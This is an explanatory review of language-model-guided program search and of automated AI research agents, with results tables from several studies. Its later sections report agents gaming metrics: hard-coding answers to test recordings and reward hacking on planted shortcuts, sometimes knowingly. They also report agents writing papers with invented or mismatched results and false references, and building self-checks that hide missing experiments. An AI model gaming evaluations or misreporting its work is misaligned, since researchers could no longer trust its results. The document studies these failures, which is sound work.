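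People also contributed to the results. On the related problem of finding a lower bound for how fast cap sets grow with n, FunSearch raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the code and noticed that it treated certain groups of digits alike. When they restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, the bound rose to 2.2202, so most of the gain came after people had narrowed the search space.

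FunSearch also wrote a rule for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and have to fit into as few bins as possible. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. On the largest of four standard sets of problems, best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 4.94%, and FunSearch's rule exceeded it by 2.47%, although the rule had evolved on smaller problems. FunSearch's rule uses the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill.

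### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolves one short function, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

The user supplies an evaluator and a working program, and marks the parts that may change. The prompt contains earlier programs, their results, and often background material such as equations or papers. The model replies with edits to the current program. In the original system, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones. The evaluator tests each new program on easy cases first to drop bad ones early.

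For many of the mathematical problems, each program is a search method. It receives the best object found so far and a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and its score is the quality of the object it returns. Early in a run, the successful programs make large improvements to random objects. Later ones make fine adjustments, so several programs may have contributed to the final object.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
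|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.634 | 2.6358 |

The figure of 49 dates from 1969, when Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications. Applied twice, his method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

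Georgiev and colleagues then applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved on several, though they acknowledge that experts could probably have made some of the improvements with traditional methods. On average, they took at most a few hours to set up a problem. On one easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

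Much simpler systems have also set records. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, at a total cost of $28. The system is a single script that calls a model once per round and keeps no database of programs. However, the starting program already contained a numerical optimiser and the exact calculation of the radii, so the model did not have to invent either.

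Good results can also be hard to understand. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), a mathematician describes how an internal version of AlphaEvolve took one night to find a program that did much better than anything the team had found before. The team then had to work out why the program worked.

### Sampling without evolution

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether these systems need their databases, islands and rules for selecting programs. They tested two simple methods:

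- **Independent sampling** sends the same prompt many times, runs every program and keeps the best.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more with a prompt that includes three random programs from the previous batch and their scores. It starts afresh after ten batches. It uses only programs that ran successfully, but does not favour those with high scores.

The main competitor was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's code is not public. For the mathematical problems, which came from the AlphaEvolve paper, all methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts. The last two columns show how often each simple method matched or beat the more complex ShinkaEvolve.

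| Tasks | Limit per task | Complex system | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 hard optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In a fourth set of experiments, the programs answered competition maths questions by making several calls to a small language model. Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve did equally well, but on new questions both did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Each search had scored each program on only 90 noisy question results, so its choice of winner depended partly on luck.

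These results don't show that simple sampling can replace AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem. Sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve each beat the pre-AlphaEvolve records on four of the nine problems, while AlphaEvolve beat all nine, probably with a much larger budget. On the sphere problem, the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, far below the old record of 592.

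Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that always started from the same initial program. It did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the sphere problem. This is compatible with the newer results, because sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs and did at least as well as independent sampling on seven of the nine mathematical problems. Building on earlier programs therefore seems useful, but there is much less evidence that elaborate rules for choosing them help.

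### The model, the formulation and the loop

The way people formulate a problem can matter more than the search method. One of the nine problems asks for a function that makes a constant as small as possible. AlphaEvolve and the other methods built the function from four terms and lowered the constant from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. With these changes, both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

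Hints in the prompt also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints such as using the corners and trying particular solvers. It found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three without them. The same hints made both simple methods worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote them to correct that system's typical mistakes. When each system uses its own prompt, differences in their results may therefore come mostly from the prompts.

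Formulating a problem takes work that is easy to overlook. Georgiev and colleagues needed only hours per problem, but they chose problems with clear mathematical definitions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

The success of independent sampling suggests that the model contributes more than the evolutionary loop on problems of moderate difficulty. From a single prompt, the model can write a program that contains a competent optimiser. The numerical search inside the program also contributes. Each program could run for up to five minutes, so a thousand programs could search for up to 83 hours in total without another call to the model.

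Some developers of such systems seem to agree. Sebastian Risi, a co-author of the paper, works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the experiments. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a later paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues, which shares several authors with the AlphaEvolve paper. It found that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, even at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

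Other developers report that the design of the loop does matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a system that beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system, on six of nine problems at the same budget. But sequential sampling also matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine, so beating ShinkaEvolve does not show that a complex loop is necessary.

### Writing an optimiser for repeated use

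A model can also write a general search algorithm that people use on many problems without the model. *Tuning the tuner* (Willemsen, 2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to write algorithms that choose settings for programs on graphics processors. In each round, a system called LLaMEA kept the four best algorithms and asked the model for 12 new ones. Four programs on six processors gave 24 search spaces, half for developing the algorithms and half for testing them.

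On a scale where random search scores 0 and finding the optimum immediately scores 1, the two best algorithms averaged about 0.52 over all 24 spaces. They beat a genetic algorithm by 0.13 and simulated annealing by 0.28, although Willemsen had spent seven days tuning each of those on the development spaces. The comparison still favours the new algorithms somewhat, because Willemsen picked the best two of eight after seeing their results on all 24 spaces.

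The winning algorithms mostly combine known ideas. One combines local search, simulated annealing, a list of recent designs to avoid and a simple surrogate model. Describing the settings and constraints in the prompt raised the average score of the generated algorithms from 0.40 to 0.46. The algorithms generally worked on processors outside the development set, whereas one of the frozen optimisers in Chen and colleagues' benchmark did badly on new hyperparameter tasks.

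### Choosing the variables and the algorithm

In all these experiments, people had already decided what to search. *BBOWP-Bench* (Yamada, Hiroshima and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can make that decision from a plain-language description of the problem. The model names the variables, gives each a range and picks one of ten standard optimisers. A program then runs the optimiser on that search space. The 23 tasks cover hyperparameters, laboratory experiments, crash-resistant structures and simulated robots.

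Each task has three descriptions. The full one lists every variable and its allowed values, the partial one gives clues, and the third gives only the background and the goal. The score is the share of 2,000 random combinations of search space and optimiser that do no better than the model's choice. The table shows average scores over 22 tasks with 100 evaluations each.

| Description | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 |
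|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.940 | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Partial | 0.420 | 0.446 | 0.354 | 0.439 |
| Background only | 0.491 | 0.443 | 0.426 | 0.446 |

Human experts who had read the full descriptions scored 0.927, so the models did about as well with the same information. The models also adapted the algorithm to the evaluation budget. With 100 evaluations, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a form of Bayesian optimisation (including TPE) for 78% of tasks. With 10,000 evaluations, it chose Bayesian optimisation for 30% of tasks and otherwise mostly chose evolutionary methods, which suit long searches.

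Without the full description, the models often chose poor variables or ranges. In one task, the design includes the thickness of a metal wall, and the benchmark accepts values from 0.7 to 3.0. Given only the background, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a range of 1.0 to 5.0, half of which is invalid. GPT-5 mini chose 0.0005 to 0.02, which contains no valid value. But the benchmark probably measures thickness in millimetres, and GPT-5 mini's range would cover every valid thickness if it were in metres.

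The low scores therefore partly reflect conventions that the description leaves out. In a robot task, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its variables numbers instead of descriptive names, so the benchmark could not match them to its own variables and none of the evaluations counted. Three of the four models also scored higher with the background alone than with partial clues, which suggests that the score doesn't measure only how well they understood the problem. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge the matching problem, and they used only one answer per model and task.

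The models did better on familiar kinds of problem. For one common type of classifier, all four named the three most important hyperparameters from the background alone. But they could narrow a search too much even with a full description. In another hyperparameter task, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed the number of decision trees at a single value, and its search ended at 0.86, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5 mini.

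### Where writing programs stops helping

Searching for programs requires many evaluations. On one machine, a thousand tests take six weeks if each takes an hour, and 19 years if each takes a week. Running tests in parallel helps, and Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per program practical. But improvements that build on each other have to be made in order. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for matrix multiplication needed 15 successive changes, which would take at least 15 weeks at a week per test.

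A slow evaluator also removes the main advantage of writing a search program. The circle-packing program can try a huge number of layouts because checking one takes almost no time. A program that tunes a chemical process can't run the process a million times, so it has to search a surrogate model, and the surrogate's accuracy limits how good the result can be.

The score also has to show which failures came closest to success. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues have since shown that program search can help with theorem proving. However, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes performed poorly when the score did not improve gradually.

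Some qualities of a program, such as simplicity or elegance, are hard to compute. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade them, but Novikov and colleagues have not optimised the system for this. A search that relies on such grades may favour programs that the grader overrates.

Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. An accurate simulator can replace the experiment. AlphaEvolve developed Google's scheduling rule in a simulation based on past workloads, and measurements after Google introduced the rule confirmed the gain. Predictions in biology are less reliable, as Maus and colleagues found when they tested their peptides in the laboratory.

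Writing a program is not always the better choice, even with a fast evaluator. AlphaEvolve found worse molecules than Maus and colleagues' system, which edits molecules directly.

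## What does this mean for research that language models run themselves?

Autoresearch uses the same optimisation loop, with the edited training code as the design, the experiment as the evaluation and the experiment log as the history. But research has to produce claims as well as designs. Someone who needs a fast program can use the fastest one found, while a researcher also reports how much faster it is and why. A weak search therefore produces a mediocre program and, in research, may also lead to a false conclusion.

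### How weaknesses in search become errors in research

A research agent that searches greedily commits early to its first plausible explanation or method and never seriously tests another. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs on eight kinds of scientific task, such as identifying dissolved ions or working out a hidden circuit. In 53% of the reasoning records, the agent made a claim without designing an experiment to test it. Only 7% of the records contained several independent tests of one hypothesis.

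Newer agents can commit too early to a whole project. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave agents research directions chosen by scientists and asked for follow-up papers. In one project, GPT-5.6 Sol worked hard on its method, then acknowledged that the method still needed too much data and did worse than the existing one on three new materials. It wrote the paper around those results instead of trying a different approach. The researchers read the records of 64 projects and found that agents accepted a known shortfall in 34 of them.

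A research agent that makes little use of evidence, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the gene experiments, reaches the same conclusion it would have reached without the experiment. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored a result they had obtained in 68% of the records, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The 68% figure probably overstates the harm, because ignored results were most common (82%) in routine work such as running simulations, where the agents did best and many outputs need no response. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also several generations old.

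In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents could repair a system without identifying what had gone wrong. They usually gathered evidence that could distinguish the possible causes, and they reliably revised their diagnosis when shown a single piece of evidence on its own. They could also find the decisive observation in a full record when told what to expect under each cause. But they could not work out what to expect themselves, so they could run the right experiment and still misdiagnose the system.

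Poor calibration affects both which experiments an agent runs and which results it reports. An overconfident model will drop some promising ideas too early and treat some flimsy results as settled. *Agon* (2026) describes a large automated research system that, in one example, ran a quick five-episode trial of the sort used to check that code works and mistook it for a finished result.

These parallels are plausible, but none of the studies tested whether the models that search most greedily for numbers also commit earliest to a hypothesis.

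### The best of 100 equal configurations

Picking the best of many results can produce false claims even when an agent reasons well. Suppose 100 configurations of an image classifier all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their measured accuracies vary independently around it, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest of the 100 measurements is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 81.3%. If the agent ran that configuration again, it would get 80% on average. There is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 configurations looks two or more standard deviations better than it is.

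Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study it in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. For K equally good candidates with independent noise of standard deviation e,

expected overstatement = κ × e,

where κ is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

If the candidates really differ, and their true quality has a standard deviation of s, part of the winner's lead is genuine:

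genuine share of the lead = s² ÷ (s² + e²).

When s equals e, the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.5e above the average candidate but is really about 1.8e better. The agent has found a good configuration, but its reported score is about 1.8e too high.

In one of Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction for sorting questions by type or bank customers' queries by topic. In each round it wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. They also tested GEPA, an established program for improving prompts. The table compares the gains, in percentage points, that each loop measured with those on 600 held-out questions.

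| Loop and task | Questions used for selection | Measured gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, question types | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Simple loop, question types | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Simple loop, bank queries | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Simple loop, bank queries | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, question types | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
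| GEPA, bank queries | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With only 16 questions, most or all of the measured gain did not carry over to held-out questions. These results are averages over a few runs, so the small held-out gains are uncertain, but the overstatement with 16 questions is far too large to be due to chance.

A configuration that scores well by luck can also block later progress. In the classifier example, a new configuration with a true accuracy of 81% would have only a 31% chance of beating the lucky score of 81.3%, so the loop would probably reject a real improvement. Hu and Tang saw a pattern consistent with this but could not isolate its effect.

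Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help. Requiring statistical significance lost most of the available gain on the question-type task because it rejected useful changes along with those that scored well by chance. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection gave a more accurate report of the gain. This used a tenth as many evaluations as a loop with 16 questions and removed the overstatement on average, although individual estimates were still off by about six points.

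### When predictions replace experiments

The winner's curse also arises when an agent selects ideas by their predicted results. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how language models are trained. They estimate that running every proposal in such a project could cost over $16 million, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict the results instead, using records of 100 real experiments.

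When those records stayed fixed, Qwen learned to propose changes that GPT-6 Sol overrated. After 128 training steps, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In one family of models, a harmful change to the optimiser went from making up 30% of the proposals to 79%.

In their full method, Lin and colleagues periodically ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the real results to its records. With these results, GPT-6 Sol still picked the better proposal 61% of the time after 128 steps, and the harmful change fell to 8% of proposals. On new tasks, the trained Qwen's proposals improved the models more on average than GPT-6 Sol's did. But 39% of Qwen's proposals for ordinary language models, which write one token after another, made those models worse, so each proposal needed a real test.

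### Fresh seeds and the removal of edits

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. Training the same configuration with new seeds shows how much of its score was due to luck. In June 2026, Jain and Linares built this check into an automated loop (*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose hyperparameters for neural networks that steer a spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller. After Claude had finished, a program checked its results in three steps.

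1. **Measure the noise.** The program trains a fixed comparison configuration with ten seeds.
2. **Use fresh seeds.** It retrains the agent's leading configurations with ten new seeds. A configuration passes if its average beats the comparison by at least two standard deviations of the noise and every run meets the safety rules.
3. **Undo each edit.** It returns one setting at a time to its default and measures the effect.

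In the rendezvous task, the score is the average final distance from the target, in metres. In the docking task, the spacecraft also has to fly around a forbidden zone, and entering it worsens the score. Lower scores are better in both tasks.

| Result | Rendezvous | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison configuration, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Agent's best single run | 0.094 | 0.33 |
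| Chosen configuration, ten fresh seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Best of random search | 0.635 | 6.46, failed the rules |

The gains over the comparison easily passed the two-standard-deviation test. The fresh seeds were more useful for choosing between the agent's own candidates. In the docking task, where lower scores are better, the network behind the best single run (0.33) averaged 0.61 over fresh seeds. Jain and Linares instead chose a wider network, which averaged 0.38 and varied less. A loop that kept the best run would have chosen the worse network and reported a score nearly twice as good as its average.

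In the rendezvous task, undoing edits one at a time showed that five of the nine mattered on their own, including changes to the number of demonstrations and the length of training. Undoing any one of the other four had no measurable effect, but undoing all four together nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. A researcher who tested edits only one at a time would have wrongly dismissed those four. In the docking task, more demonstrations and longer training were enough to pass every check.

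The random searches were a weaker comparison because, in the rendezvous task, none of their configurations trained for as long as the agent's best one. Jain and Linares also ran the agent only once on each task, so another run might find better or worse settings. Fresh seeds can reveal a lucky training run, but detecting a program that merely suits the test cases requires cases that the loop has never used.

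### One metric, two coding agents

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) compared loops with and without held-out data. The task came from an app that checks recitation of the Quran from memory. Given an imperfect speech-recognition transcript, a program had to identify the recited verses, assign each word to its verse, and reject recordings that were not recitation. The score was the sum of the error rates for these three jobs, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0.

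Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote a program from scratch in three runs. In the first study, the agents could see all 258 recordings, and a report on each failure listed the correct verses. In the second, they saw 151 recordings, the report left out the correct verses, and the researchers tested the final programs on the other 107. The table gives averages over the three runs.

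| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study, verse numbers written into the code | 0 | 19–41 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

In the first study, both agents invented similar general methods. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to add special cases for single recordings. Codex continued and wrote answers to particular recordings into its programs. For example, one program linked a single garbled transcript to its verse. The instructions did not forbid this, but such a rule is useless for any other recording.

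Askarbekuly and colleagues therefore describe Claude Code as a generaliser and Codex as a metric-maximiser, though only for the programs in this experiment. That limit matters because in the second study, Codex's programs no longer contained memorised answers, and they identified and divided verses in held-out recitations better than Claude Code's. Codex's total was worse only because its program accepted one recording it should have rejected. The test set had only two such recordings, so that mistake alone added 0.5 to the score of one run.

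The researchers had also told both agents about the held-out test and isolated the runs from one another, so they can't say which change stopped the memorising. They added the isolation after a Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through shared files and Claude Code had twice left notes for future runs. They discarded the contaminated runs from the second study.

The loop's best program was still useful. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the app's hand-built system, and has replaced that system. The hand-built system was not designed for this metric, so these scores do not show how agents compare with human programmers.

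### Honest overfitting and deliberate shortcuts

Codex's programs in the second study scored much better on visible recordings than on held-out ones, even though they contained no memorised answers. This is ordinary overfitting, in which a program fits chance patterns in the data although its author has followed the rules. A deliberate shortcut exploits something that the agent knows is forbidden or will not be available in real use. Both produce a gap between visible and held-out scores, so telling them apart requires reading the code, the instructions and the agent's reasoning.

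*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) planted shortcuts in three artificial prediction tasks. In one, the same users appear in the training data and the visible test, so a program can look up a user's past results, but the hidden test contains only new users. In another, the visible test contains near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so any gain over 50% accuracy that is too large to be luck comes from fitting the visible test.

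Seven agents tried to get the best visible score. Half of the runs included a warning against shortcuts such as data leaks, duplicates and overlapping users. The table shows the percentage of runs that AI judges classed as reward hacking, meaning the program raised its visible score in a way that failed on the hidden test.

| Agent's model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
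| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Average | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The warning clearly helped GPT-5.4 but made little difference on average. Kimi K2.5's rate is misleadingly low because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs.

These percentages are not rates of deliberate cheating, because the judges' instructions explicitly included ordinary optimisation that fails on the hidden test. Looking up a returning user's past results is also normal practice, and without the warning an agent could not know that the hidden test had only new users. The runs with a warning are therefore better evidence of rule-breaking.

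In runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents nearly always wrote something that showed they had noticed the shortcut, but many described it as a success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid but submitted it anyway in 35% of these runs, compared with 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of gaming here, although Opus 4.8 memorised nothing in the recitation task. The model versions and the definitions of gaming differ, so neither result shows a lasting trait of Claude. Gaming also depends on the set-up. Prasad and colleagues ran Karpathy's original autoresearch task with five agents and saw no cheating, even when they set unrealistic targets. However, they ran it only a few times, and the task contained no planted shortcut.

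### Papers that do not match their experiments

A research agent can also misreport experiments it ran honestly, or report experiments it never ran. In May 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* using ResearchArena, a program that guides an agent from a topic to a finished paper. Three agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, 117 in total, and the researchers compared every paper with its code and logs.

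| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Results or settings that do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments that depart from the plan or paper | 18% | 21% | 33% |

An underpowered experiment is too small to support its conclusion, for example because it uses one small dataset or a single seed. Codex often presented its papers as pilot studies, which kept its claims accurate even though its evidence was limited. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time running them and sometimes invented results.

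This is easy to miss from the papers alone. An AI reviewer without access to the files gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files, the average fell by 0.85. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Faster hardware did not improve Codex's papers, so lack of computing power was probably not the main problem.

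Only some of the newer agents in *Into the Unknown* were more reliable. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and 114 of the 135 papers failed at least one integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match the code. GPT-6 Astra passed every check on 11 of its papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents had no papers that passed every check. No paper met all the conditions the scientists set.

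This standard is strict because one failed check fails the whole paper. Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the individual integrity checks. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own papers. Still, the researchers read the project records and found that the agent checked its own work too leniently in 58 of 64 projects, which supports the general finding. For example, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check showed all 41 runs as complete.

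### Where the evaluator is exact

None of these errors can make a false theorem pass a sound proof checker, because the checker tests every step, however the agent found the proof. An agent that searches greedily or ignores its failures wastes computation, but this doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. Most of FunSearch's runs missed the record cap set, for example, but the set is still valid. The winner's curse also disappears, because an exact test has no noise that could inflate the best result. In 2026, AI systems proved major theorems with computer-checked proofs, including one that settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

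An exact score can still measure the wrong thing. The recitation program's score contained no random error, but it covered only a sample of recordings, so Codex could lower it by memorising answers. A cap set's size doesn't have this problem, because it is the goal itself. In mathematics, the remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the theorem people had in mind, so someone still has to check what the agent proved.

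### Sorting research tasks by their evaluation

The evidence suggests the following order, starting with the tasks whose results are easiest to trust.

| Research task | Cost of a test | Accuracy of a test | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a formal statement or find a mathematical object | Usually low | Exact | Hard, if the statement is right |
| Make a program faster | Low | Timings vary, and tests cover only some inputs | Possible where tests are missing |
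| Improve a predictor on a fixed dataset | Low | Exact for that sample only | Easy without held-out data |
| Tune a training run | Minutes to weeks | Noisy | Possible through lucky seeds and repeated selection |
| Design a molecule or choose genes to test | Days to months in a laboratory | Noisy | Hard in a real experiment, easier in a simulator |
| Explain a cause or choose a research question | Expert time | A matter of judgement | Easy, since a polished argument can hide weak evidence |

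An agent can work largely unsupervised on the first kind of task. For tasks in the middle rows, the loop needs fresh seeds, held-out data and files that the agent cannot alter. Repeating a run with fresh seeds is practical when training takes five minutes, as in the tuning experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, but ten repeats of a week-long run would take ten weeks on one machine. For the last kind, people have to examine the reasoning and the experiment files as well as the paper.

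Recent measurements fit this order. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

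Research agents can speed up a field despite these weaknesses if good tests catch enough of their mistakes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the estimate.
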